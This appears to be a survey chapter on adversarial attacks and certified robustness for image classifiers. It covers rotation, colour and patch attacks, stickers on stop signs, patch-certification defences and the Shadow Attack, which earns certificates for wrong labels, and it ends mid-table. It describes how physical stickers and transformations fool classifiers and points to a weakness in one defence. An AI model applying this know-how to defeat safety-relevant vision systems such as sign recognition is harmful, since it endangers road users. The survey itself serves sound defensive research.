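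Practical ℓ0 verifiers therefore split the problem. CoVerD chooses larger sets of pixels so that every group of t pixels falls inside at least one of them. It then tries to prove each set safe, and divides any set it cannot prove safe into smaller ones. Adding the tighter bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) reused parts of one proof in later ones, which was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier method of reusing proofs.

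*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) made a larger advance. Its verifier can require only some of the changed pixels to fall in a chosen set and leave the rest free. If it proves such a case safe, it can skip all the more specific cases that case contains. It first samples cases to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest, and it passes the hardest remaining cases to an exact solver.

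Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch against five-pixel changes on eleven networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The networks classified 1,058 of the 1,100 cases correctly. An attack search had already ruled out 318 of these, leaving 740 candidates. FocusBranch proved 641 of them robust, compared with 375 for the improved version of CoVerD and 100 for the original.

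The 87% success rate applies only to the candidates. Across all 1,100 cases, certified accuracy is about 58%, attacks are known for 29%, 9% remain undecided, and the other 4% are ordinary mistakes.

These proofs are still limited to small networks and a few pixels. On one Fashion-MNIST network, FocusBranch proved 32 of 54 candidates robust at five pixels but only 4 of 47 at six. Deng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten images at three pixels. Five were candidates, and the verifier proved four of them robust.

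## Rotations, shifts, warps and colour changes

Turning a photograph by a few degrees, moving it sideways or tinting it rarely changes what people say it shows. But each of these changes alters many pixels, often by a lot, so the result usually lies outside all the norm balls discussed so far. From 2017 on, researchers used such changes to attack networks with max-norm adversarial training. Verification researchers responded by writing specifications for the change itself, so that a proof covers, for example, every rotation between −30° and 30°.

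### How far a one-pixel shift moves an image

If the left half of a 28 × 28 greyscale image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), moving the picture one pixel to the right turns a column of 28 white pixels black. Each of these pixels changes by 1, so the max norm of the change is 1, which is ten times a certified radius of 0.1 and about 32 times the radius of 8/255 that is common on CIFAR-10. The change has an ℓ1 norm of 28 and an ℓ2 norm of about 5.3, also far above the radii of 1 and 0.3 that Croce and Hein certified for images of this size. A max-norm ball big enough to include the shifted image would need a radius of 1, and would then contain every possible image.

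A max-norm certificate does cover very small movements. Software that shifts an image by a fraction of a pixel averages neighbouring values, so a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the pixel values in the column at the edge by 0.1. A rotation moves each point in proportion to its distance from the centre. At the top of this image, 13.5 pixels from the centre, a rotation of about 0.4° moves the edge by a tenth of a pixel, so a certificate at ε = 0.1 covers rotations of this image up to about that angle.

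### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested networks on larger rotations and shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, first titled *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*. They rotated each image by up to 30° either way and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Their strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five positions along each axis, and succeeded if the network misclassified any of the resulting images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

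| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | One random movement | Worst movement on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 |
| MNIST | max-norm attacks | 98.65 | 88.02 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | max-norm attacks | 80.21 | 58.33 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |

None of these networks had a certificate, and the max-norm ones were trained adversarially. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a certified network would have classified the rotated images.

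On MNIST, max-norm training made the network less robust because it increased its vulnerability to shifts. When the attacker could only shift the image, the ordinary network kept 89.80% accuracy and the max-norm network kept 34.13%. With only rotations, both kept about 71% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, the max-norm network did slightly better than the ordinary one against the full attack, but its accuracy was still only 6%.

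Gradient ascent, the usual attack, is a poor test of robustness to rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of gradient ascent on the angle and position left 62.69% accuracy, while picking the worst of ten random movements left 20.13% and searching the grid left 2.80%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against angle and position and found many low peaks, where gradient ascent gets stuck. Gradient attacks usually come close to the worst case only when they change pixels. An attacker who rotates images therefore doesn't need access to the network's internals, and a defender who tests only with gradient attacks will overestimate the network's robustness.

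Even the grid can miss failures, because its angles are 2° apart and the angles that fool a network are scattered instead of forming one continuous range.

Engstrom and colleagues ruled out cropping as the explanation for the networks' errors. Rotating an image cuts off its corners, which might remove the object, so they added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on images with this border still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

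Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid attack to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these figures to 97.32%, 69.17% and 52.76%. Engstrom and colleagues then had the network classify several randomly moved copies of each test image and return the most common answer. Combining this vote with worst-of-ten training raised accuracy to 98%, 82% and 56%. These accuracies were measured under attack, not proven, but later work used a similar vote to certify robustness.

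Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that shifting the input by one pixel significantly changed the predicted representation of about 40% of test images in models that were then state of the art. With their remedy, which chooses how to crop the image before classifying it, a one-pixel shift could fool the model on less than 5% of images, but accuracy fell by 1%. Such repairs tend to work only for the kind of change they target. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change of architecture that makes networks much more robust to shifts but does not significantly help with rotation or scaling.

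### Smooth warps and colour shifts

The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets each pixel move separately, whereas a rotation moves every pixel by the same rule. It gives each pixel of the new image an arrow pointing to the place in the old image from which to take its value. It then adjusts the arrows to minimise the sum of two terms. The first falls as the network's output moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong class. The second grows when neighbouring arrows differ, which keeps the warp smooth.

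The warping attack fooled undefended networks on almost every image. Xiao and colleagues also tried it on adversarially trained networks, none of which had a certificate. The attacks used in training had a max-norm limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Against networks trained with PGD, warps succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images, depending on the architecture, while two pixel attacks within the training limit succeeded on 1% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, warps succeeded on 49% of images for a small network, compared with 21% to 23% for the pixel attacks. For a large network, warps succeeded on 32% and the pixel attacks on 14% to 15%.

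To check that the warped pictures looked natural, the researchers showed people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell. Those were large photographs altered to fool an undefended network, though, so the result doesn't establish that the warps used on the defended networks were equally hard to see. The attack also penalises uneven warps without setting a limit on them. A defender who wants a certificate must first choose a limit. (Smooth changes have another use, in the Shadow Attack, which gives a wrong label a valid certificate.)

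Colour changes can leave every outline in place and still be as large as possible in max norm. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) converted each CIFAR-10 image to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how strong the colour is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue components). They added one random amount to the hue of all pixels and another to the saturation, and kept the value fixed. This can turn pure red into pure green, which changes the red and green components by 1 each.

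This colour-shift attack, with up to 1,000 random tries per image, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network with max-norm adversarial training, but no certificate, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other changes of this general kind.

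They justified the attack with psychological evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour. This justification is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes, horses and trucks. It would be less convincing for a classifier that had to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

The same attack was much less effective in a later test. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 2,966 images that an ImageNet network, adversarially trained at a max-norm radius of 4/255, had classified correctly. It succeeded on 14.2% of them, while a newer attack that recolours different regions of a picture separately succeeded on 92.2%. The two tests of the simple colour shift used different networks and datasets, so they can't show why it was less effective in the later one, but max-norm training clearly did not protect the ImageNet network from recolouring in general.

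Fazlija and colleagues also asked people to rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The simple colour shifts averaged about −1.1 and the newer attack's pictures about −1.7, compared with roughly +0.9 to +1.0 for the unaltered photographs in the same experiments. People can usually see the colour changes, which matters for an attacker who must avoid notice. But the 2018 objection to certificates depends only on the true label staying the same, and people can recognise a horse in an obviously tinted photograph.

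### From a range of angles to bounds on pixels

A transformation with one parameter, such as a rotation angle, turns a single image into a continuous family of images. The family stretches far from the original in max norm, yet it contains only a tiny fraction of the images at that distance. A verifier can therefore hope to prove something about the family even though the ball that encloses it contains nearly everything. If g(θ) is the image rotated by θ, the statement to prove is:

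for every θ between −30° and 30°, the class of g(θ) equals the class of the original image.

Standard verifiers expect upper and lower limits on each pixel, but a rotation is specified as a range of angles. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, software rotates that pixel's position backwards to find where it came from in the original. That point usually falls between four pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four weighted towards the nearer ones. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from left to right and b from top to bottom, the weights for the top-left, top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right pixels are (1 − a)(1 − b), a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and ab.

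To see how the value depends on the angle, consider a pixel 10 pixels to the right of the centre, in the last black row before a white area. Rotating the picture by θ makes this pixel take its value from a place 10·sin θ rows further into the white area. Its value is therefore 10·sin θ until that reaches 1, at about 5.7°, and stays at 1 for larger angles.

For angles from 0° to 5°, interval bounds only place the pixel's value between 0 and 0.872. Two sloping lines give much tighter bounds. With θ in degrees, the value always lies between 0.1743·θ and 0.1746·θ, which are never more than about 0.002 apart. Bounds that depend on θ also preserve the link between pixels, which all share one angle. With separate intervals, the verifier must also cover impossible images in which one corner has turned by 5° and another has not turned.

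*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that finds such lines automatically for rotation, scaling and other geometric changes. For rotation, it samples several angles, computes the rotated image at each, and fits two lines to every pixel. The lower line must lie on or below all the sampled values, with the smallest possible average gap, and the upper line must lie on or above them.

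The lines are still guesses, because a pixel's value could cross them between two samples. To correct them, DeepG calculates a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the gap between value and line can change per degree. It divides the range into short pieces, measures the gap at the middle of each, and subtracts the most that the gap could shrink before the end of the piece. If the limit is 0.2 per degree and a piece is 1° wide, the end is 0.5° from the middle, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.1. DeepG then moves the whole line by the worst case over all pieces. It keeps dividing the piece that produced the worst case until the correction is accurate enough. The corrected lines bound the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

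A verifier then carries the lines through the network, layer by layer, much as CROWN does for a max-norm ball.

Verifiers cut a wide range such as ±30° into many short intervals and certify each one, because a single line can't follow a bend in a pixel's value. Between 0° and 10°, the pixel in the example rises to 1 and then stops rising, and the best lower line falls 0.43 below the true value at the bend. Splitting the range at 5° and fitting new lines to each half reduces this gap to 0.11. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses piecewise linear bounds instead of single lines, which makes it more precise on wide intervals but requires a slower solver. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses plain intervals on a very large number of tiny ranges, together with training that makes these crude bounds work.

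### Smoothing over the parameter

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended randomised smoothing from pixel noise to transformations. For a brightness change, TSS shifts the brightness of each whole copy of the picture by a random amount and takes the vote over the copies.

The proof relies on the fact that two successive brightness shifts are equivalent to a single shift by their sum. If an attacker brightens a picture by α and the classifier then adds a random shift centred on 0, this is the same as adding a random shift centred on α to the original. The attacker can only move the centre of the distribution, so the votes can change only by a limited amount. The formula from ordinary smoothing still applies, but the radius is now a limit on the brightness shift. If σ = 0.3 and the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the vote stays the same for every brightness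 shift of up to 0.38. On a full-size ImageNet picture, a shift of 0.38 has an ℓ2 norm of about 149, whereas the pixel-noise certificates described earlier reached radii of at most a few units.

Blurs and whole-pixel shifts add up in the same way, as long as the software fills the gap left by a shift with a mirror image of the picture. Contrast needs a more complicated argument, because changing the contrast also rescales any earlier brightness shift.

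Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. Li and colleagues therefore return to ordinary pixel noise for rotation and scaling. They rotate the image by many closely spaced angles and calculate an ℓ2 certificate around each rotated copy. If every image at an angle in between lies inside a neighbouring copy's certified ball, and all copies get the correct class, the whole range of angles has a certificate.

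The proof must also show that no in-between image lies outside the chain. TSS measures distances at a finer set of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound them at all other angles. In one CIFAR-10 configuration, it used 556 copies per image and 200 finer sample points for each gap between neighbours. The finer points add little computation because the network doesn't classify them.

The table shows results, in per cent, on 500 full-size ImageNet pictures. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. An undefended network was 74.4% accurate on the unaltered pictures.

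| What the attacker may change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness by ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast by ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Position by up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Angle by ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Size by ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Angle by ±30°, brightness by ±20%, and any ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 14.0 |
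| Blur (squared radius up to 10), position by up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast by ±20% each | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |

Smoothing works well against brightness and contrast changes. Its certified accuracy is close to an undefended network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, while attacks severely reduce the undefended network's accuracy. Under rotation attacks, the smoothed network is no more accurate than the undefended one, and under scaling attacks it is 13 points less accurate. Pixel noise makes pictures harder to classify, which seems to lower accuracy in these two cases by more than the added robustness raises it. However, the smoothed network has a proof of robustness, which the undefended network lacks, and a stronger attack might lower the undefended network's accuracy further.

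On CIFAR-10, TSS, which uses smoothing, certified 70.6% of images for rotations of ±10° and 63.6% for ±30°. Li and colleagues report 62.5% and 10.6% for DeepG over the same ranges, so smoothing helped more over the wider range.

### Results in 2026

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues rebuilt DeepG to run on graphics processors in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026). They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that recognise a runway during landing. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's optimisation software with a direct formula for the best line, and its repeated subdivision with a fixed fine grid. Super-DeepG's certificates hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing.

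On the first 100 MNIST test images, Super-DeepG certified 98% for rotations of ±30°, which was every image that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65% for rotations of ±10°, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 74%. DeepG certified the same percentages on the same networks but took 211 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.4 seconds for Super-DeepG, and about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with under 8 seconds. Some of the difference in speed comes from hardware, since DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

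Super-DeepG also handles networks without geometric training. For rotations of ±10° on CIFAR-10, it certified 65% of images on one network, while the method that uses plain intervals never certified more than 23%, however finely it divided the range. On networks with training designed for plain intervals, both methods certified about 63%. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of ±5°, using a network from the annual verification competition that had no special training for rotation.

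Since 2019, the methods have therefore improved mainly in speed and in the size of the networks they can handle. All of them still certify between 63% and 71% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of ±10°, though the networks and test images differ. None of these certificates covers the attack by Engstrom and colleagues, which combined rotations of ±30° with shifts of 3 pixels.

### What a transformation certificate still assumes

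A certificate for rotation covers one exact formula for rotating images, including its rules for interpolation and for filling empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network with black corners and tested it with mirrored ones, or the reverse. TSS avoids this problem for rotation by painting everything outside a central circle black. The TSS brightness formula adds a constant to every pixel without capping the result, whereas real cameras and image files cap pixel values at full white.

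The ℓ2 allowance in the table is meant to cover an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely, but 0.05 is very small. Rounding a full-size ImageNet picture to the usual 256 brightness levels typically changes it by about 0.4 in ℓ2 distance. The certificates for some pictures will cover larger changes, but the stated guarantee extends only to 0.05.

The defender also has to choose the transformation and its range. A proof for rotations within ±10° does not cover 11°, and a proof for brightness and contrast does not cover the hue shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran. Parameter smoothing could probably cover hue shifts, since two of them combine into one, but only if the defender thinks to include them. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes it easier to specify the transformation for models that match images with text. A user describes the change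 in a text prompt, and the method calculates how far the model's representation can move in the direction of that change before the prediction switches. Other methods learn the possible changes from a generative model.

Verifying combinations takes a lot of computation because every extra parameter multiplies the number of cases. The range that Engstrom and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 splits into 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces per image if the intervals are 1° for the angle and a fifth of a pixel for each direction of shift. Adding brightness in ten steps would make it 540,000. The smoothing method avoids this growth for blurs, shifts, brightness and contrast, which it can handle together with one formula. However, none of the combinations that Li and colleagues certified includes both a rotation and a shift.

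## Patches and stickers

A patch attack changes only one small area of the image, whereas the transformations in the previous section move or recolour all of it. The attacker can paint anything inside the patch and doesn't try to hide it. Researchers have printed such patches and stuck them on real objects, so the attacker doesn't need access to the image file.

### A printed patch that works in any scene

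Most earlier attacks calculated a change for one particular image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) looked for a single patch that would make a classifier give a chosen answer, such as "toaster", in any scene. At each training step, they pasted the patch onto a random photograph at a random position, size and angle, then adjusted it to raise the probability of "toaster". The finished patch works on average over these cases, so an attacker can print it without knowing what else the camera will see.

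Brown and colleagues trained patches against five ImageNet classifiers and tested each patch size on 400 random images. In one version, they trained on four of the networks and tested on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the patch. In a physical test, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker next to the banana, its classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also fooled a phone app that they had not trained against, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

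Their explanation is that an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. "Toaster" is the wrong label for a photograph of a banana and a large sticker, even if the photograph has no single true label.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real American stop sign. They first calculated a change to the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then restricted the change to sticker-shaped areas there. They optimised the pattern over many photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and favoured colours a printer can reproduce.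 The stickers resembled graffiti, which people are used to seeing on road signs.

The researchers attacked two undefended classifiers that they had built themselves. One recognised American signs with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and had 95.7% accuracy. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier output the speed limit that the attacker had chosen. The table gives success rates in per cent.

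| What they put on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, with a subtle pattern | American | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers in the form of "love" and "hate" graffiti | American | 66.7 | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80 | 87.5 |

The samples are small, and the 80% figure represents 12 of 15 photographs. The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign sat where the attack expected it. When they cropped the images semi-randomly, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still misread the sign in some way in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

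Stickers have been much less effective against cars on the market. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and drove four commercial car models past the altered signs. The attacks were meant to make the car miss the sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public detectors. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, one of which used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

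This may be partly because three of the four models, including the one that failed, store detected signs in memory. They still reacted to a sign that had been out of sight for a minute. Stickers can hide a sign from such a car only if they work at every moment of the approach.

### Why a ball of small changes does not cover a sticker

A black sticker on a white letter changes pixel values from 1 to 0. The max norm of this change is 1, however small the sticker is. As with the one-pixel shift, only a ball that contains every possible image would include the altered image.

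The ball also contains changes that a person with a sticker can't make. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a camera may not register very small changes, and that an attacker who alters a sign doesn't control the background behind it. This makes the argument that robustness in a small ball is necessary weaker for stickers than for edited image files.

### What real attackers may change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticise many papers for justifying their defences on security grounds while assuming an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations and sorted them by what the attacker is allowed to submit.

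| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given image with a change that no person can detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving | A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both cameras and guards |
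| Content-constrained | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Unconstrained | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Local robustness certificates fit the first row best. In the last three rows, the attacker doesn't have to start from any particular image. A spammer, for example, can compose a picture from scratch, so there is no original input x for a verifier to draw a ball around.

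Stickers on a stop sign belong in the second row, but Gilmer and colleagues consider them a poor example of a threat. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Eykholt and colleagues could reply that a fallen sign attracts attention, while people ignore graffiti. That is partly convincing, but the pirated boxing match is a better example because the pirate's customers need to see the picture and don't care if it has a strange border.

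Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network for handwritten digits that was adversarially trained at a max-norm radius of 0.3, and that nobody had managed to break within that radius. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a random line across the image without using any knowledge of the network. The network made a mistake after a median of six attempts.

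The simplest attacker in their paper submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein certified in three norms misclassified 47% of unaltered images. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much such errors matter. He thought security also depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models.

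### Certifying by counting votes

A patch is a special case of the ℓ0 changes described earlier, in which the altered pixels are next to each other. A 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image can therefore be in only 784 places. For each place, the possible images form a box, in which the 25 patch pixels can take any value and all the others are fixed.

The first certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, applied interval bound propagation to these boxes. It certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 47.8%. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaced interval bound propagation with a vote. Its classifier labels the image from a single narrow vertical band, with the rest blanked out. This is repeated for every possible band, and the most common label is the final prediction.

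A patch can influence only the bands that overlap it. If there are at most k of these, the attacker can at worst take k votes from the leading class and give them all to the runner-up. The lead then shrinks by 2k, so the result is safe if

votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up > 2k.

A patch of width m touches at most k = m + s − 1 bands of width s. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands of width 4, because bands that run over the right edge continue on the left. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the lead must be more than 2 × 8 = 16.

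| Votes before the attack | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | No |

The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the network works inside. Because the defender can classify every band instead of a random sample, the certificate holds with certainty, unlike those from ordinary randomised smoothing. The drawback is that each vote is based on a small part of the picture. Wider bands would make the votes more accurate, but a patch would overlap more of them.

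Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch, with 83.8% accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against a 42 × 42 patch, which covers about 2% of the image, with 44.6% accuracy on unattacked images. An earlier attack with patches of this size had reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0%.

### Certifying by masking twice

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that lets the classifier see most of the picture. The defender prepares a set of square masks so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. An image gets a certificate if the classifier gives the correct label under every mask and every pair of masks.

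To classify a picture that may contain a patch, the defence first applies each mask on its own. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer, which must be correct because one of the masks hid the patch. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture with a minority answer, adds every possible second mask in turn, and checks whether the answer stays the same. A wrong answer always fails this check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the mask that hides the patch gives a correct minority answer, that answer always passes, so the defence returns it. If no minority answer passes, the majority answer must be correct.

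*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied this defence to German traffic signs. The patch was a square covering 2.4% of the image, and the 36 masks gave 666 single masks and pairs to check. With normally trained networks, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

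The next table shows ImageNet results, in per cent, for one square patch covering about 2% of the picture. The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The others come from Levine and Feizi and from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting by bands, 2020 | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| Three later voting methods | 69.3 to 71.4 | 38.3 to 41.4 |
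| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE, a more efficient successor | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 |

Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5%, for their method, CertMask, which uses only one round of masks. Its voting rule seems to leave a gap. Exactly six masks hide the patch completely, so six answers are certain to be correct. When the answers disagree, CertMask returns the class with exactly six votes if there is one, and otherwise the majority class. With 36 masks, an attacker could leave seven answers correct and change the other 29 to the same wrong class, which would then win. The paper's theorems concern how often the masks cover each patch and don't exclude this case.

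MRCert has the lowest certified accuracy of the masking methods in the table because it solves a harder problem. The other certificates are calculated on clean test images, but a system in use may receive pictures that already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the existing masking defences cannot certify a picture if a patch has changed the network's answer, even when they return the correct label. MRCert, which applies up to four masks at once, certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that were successfully attacked with patches 16 pixels wide, compared with none for PatchCURE.

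### Larger, longer and more numerous patches

All these figures assume a single square patch no larger than a size the defender chooses. Certified accuracy falls as that size grows. PatchCURE's certified accuracy on ImageNet drops from 63.5% for patches 16 pixels wide to 53.4% for patches 32 pixels wide.

Shape can matter as much as area. In the voting example, a horizontal strip 25 pixels long and one pixel high has the same area as the 5 × 5 patch, but it touches 28 of the 32 bands, enough to overturn any lead. A vertical strip of the same size touches only four. Masks are also sensitive to shape. For larger images, Saxena and colleagues used masks of 38 × 38 pixels against patches of 20 × 20. A 4 × 100 strip has the same area as those patches but doesn't fit under any of the masks. A defender can add masks for strips, but doubling the number of masks from 36 to 72 raises the number of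 checks from 666 to 2,628, and the classifier must be right in all of them.

Certifying a classifier against several patches is harder than against one. Two separate 5 × 5 patches can touch 16 bands, so the leading class would need to lead by more than 32 votes, which is impossible when there are only 32 votes. A masking defence against two patches has to try its masks in groups of up to four, which makes 66,711 combinations for 36 masks. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting method they tested could certify a single 224 × 224 picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

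*Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises the same problem for medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. Eykholt and colleagues put a set of separate stickers on the road signs, so a certificate against one small square would not have covered their attack.

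## The Shadow Attack: wrong labels with valid certificates

The attacks described so far aim only for a wrong label. A system that certifies every picture it receives could stop some of them by ignoring any label without a certificate. An ordinary attack usually ends soon after the label changes, when the picture is still close to the boundary between two classes. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) notes that a picture right at that boundary would have a certified radius of 0, which would probably prompt a closer look in any working system. The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), avoids this problem by producing a wrong label with a sizeable certified radius. The certificate is valid because the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything in the certified ball.

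### Certificates for measurement and certificates in service

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "certified defence": a way of training a network, a way of measuring a finished network on test images, and a check that runs on each input in service and withholds the prediction if the proof fails. The last two use the same proofs, but measurement centres the ball on a test image, while the check in service centres it on the input received.

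Researchers measure certified accuracy on unaltered test images, so the ball surrounds the clean image x. The Shadow Attack does not affect these figures, because they cover only changes of up to ε.

A deployed system receives an unlabelled image x̂ that someone may already have altered. It can only prove that the predicted class is constant in a ball around x̂. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure as using the prediction if the received input has a certificate and abstaining otherwise.

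This procedure provably works against a limited attacker. Suppose the attacker changed x by at most ε, and the result x̂ has a certificate of radius ε. Then x lies in the certified ball around x̂, and the classifier gives both inputs the same class, so the attack fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this more generally with an "inverse ball", the set of clean inputs from which the attacker could have reached the received one. For norm balls, the inverse ball is the same as the ordinary ball. If the attacker can only insert words into a text, the defender has to check deletions instead.

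Zhou and colleagues use the same argument for patches and credit it to earlier work by Yatsura and colleagues. They assume that every image reaching the system is either unaltered or changed only by one patch of the permitted size. They also assume that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly, since their theory is about robustness, not correctness.

A system that checks certificates in service needs more robustness than certified accuracy measures. If a clean image has a certified radius R and an attacker moves it by ε, the altered image is guaranteed a radius of only R − ε. To guarantee it a certificate of radius ε, R must be at least 2ε. If R is between ε and 2ε, the attacker can't change the label but may be able to make the system abstain. The same happens with patches. To certify an image that already has one patch, the verifier must consider adding another, so some of the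 images it checks differ from the original in two places.

### A certified wrong label on the two-pixel network

The two-input network from the first section shows how a wrong label can get a certificate. It classifies the picture (0.6, 0.4) as positive, with a certificate at ε = 0.05. An attacker mirrors the picture to get (0.4, 0.6), then darkens both pixels by 0.1 to get (0.3, 0.5). Neither step changes what the picture shows. The table gives the interval bounds at ε = 0.05 around the altered picture.

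| Quantity | Value at (0.3, 0.5) | Interval over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.30 | [0.25, 0.35] |
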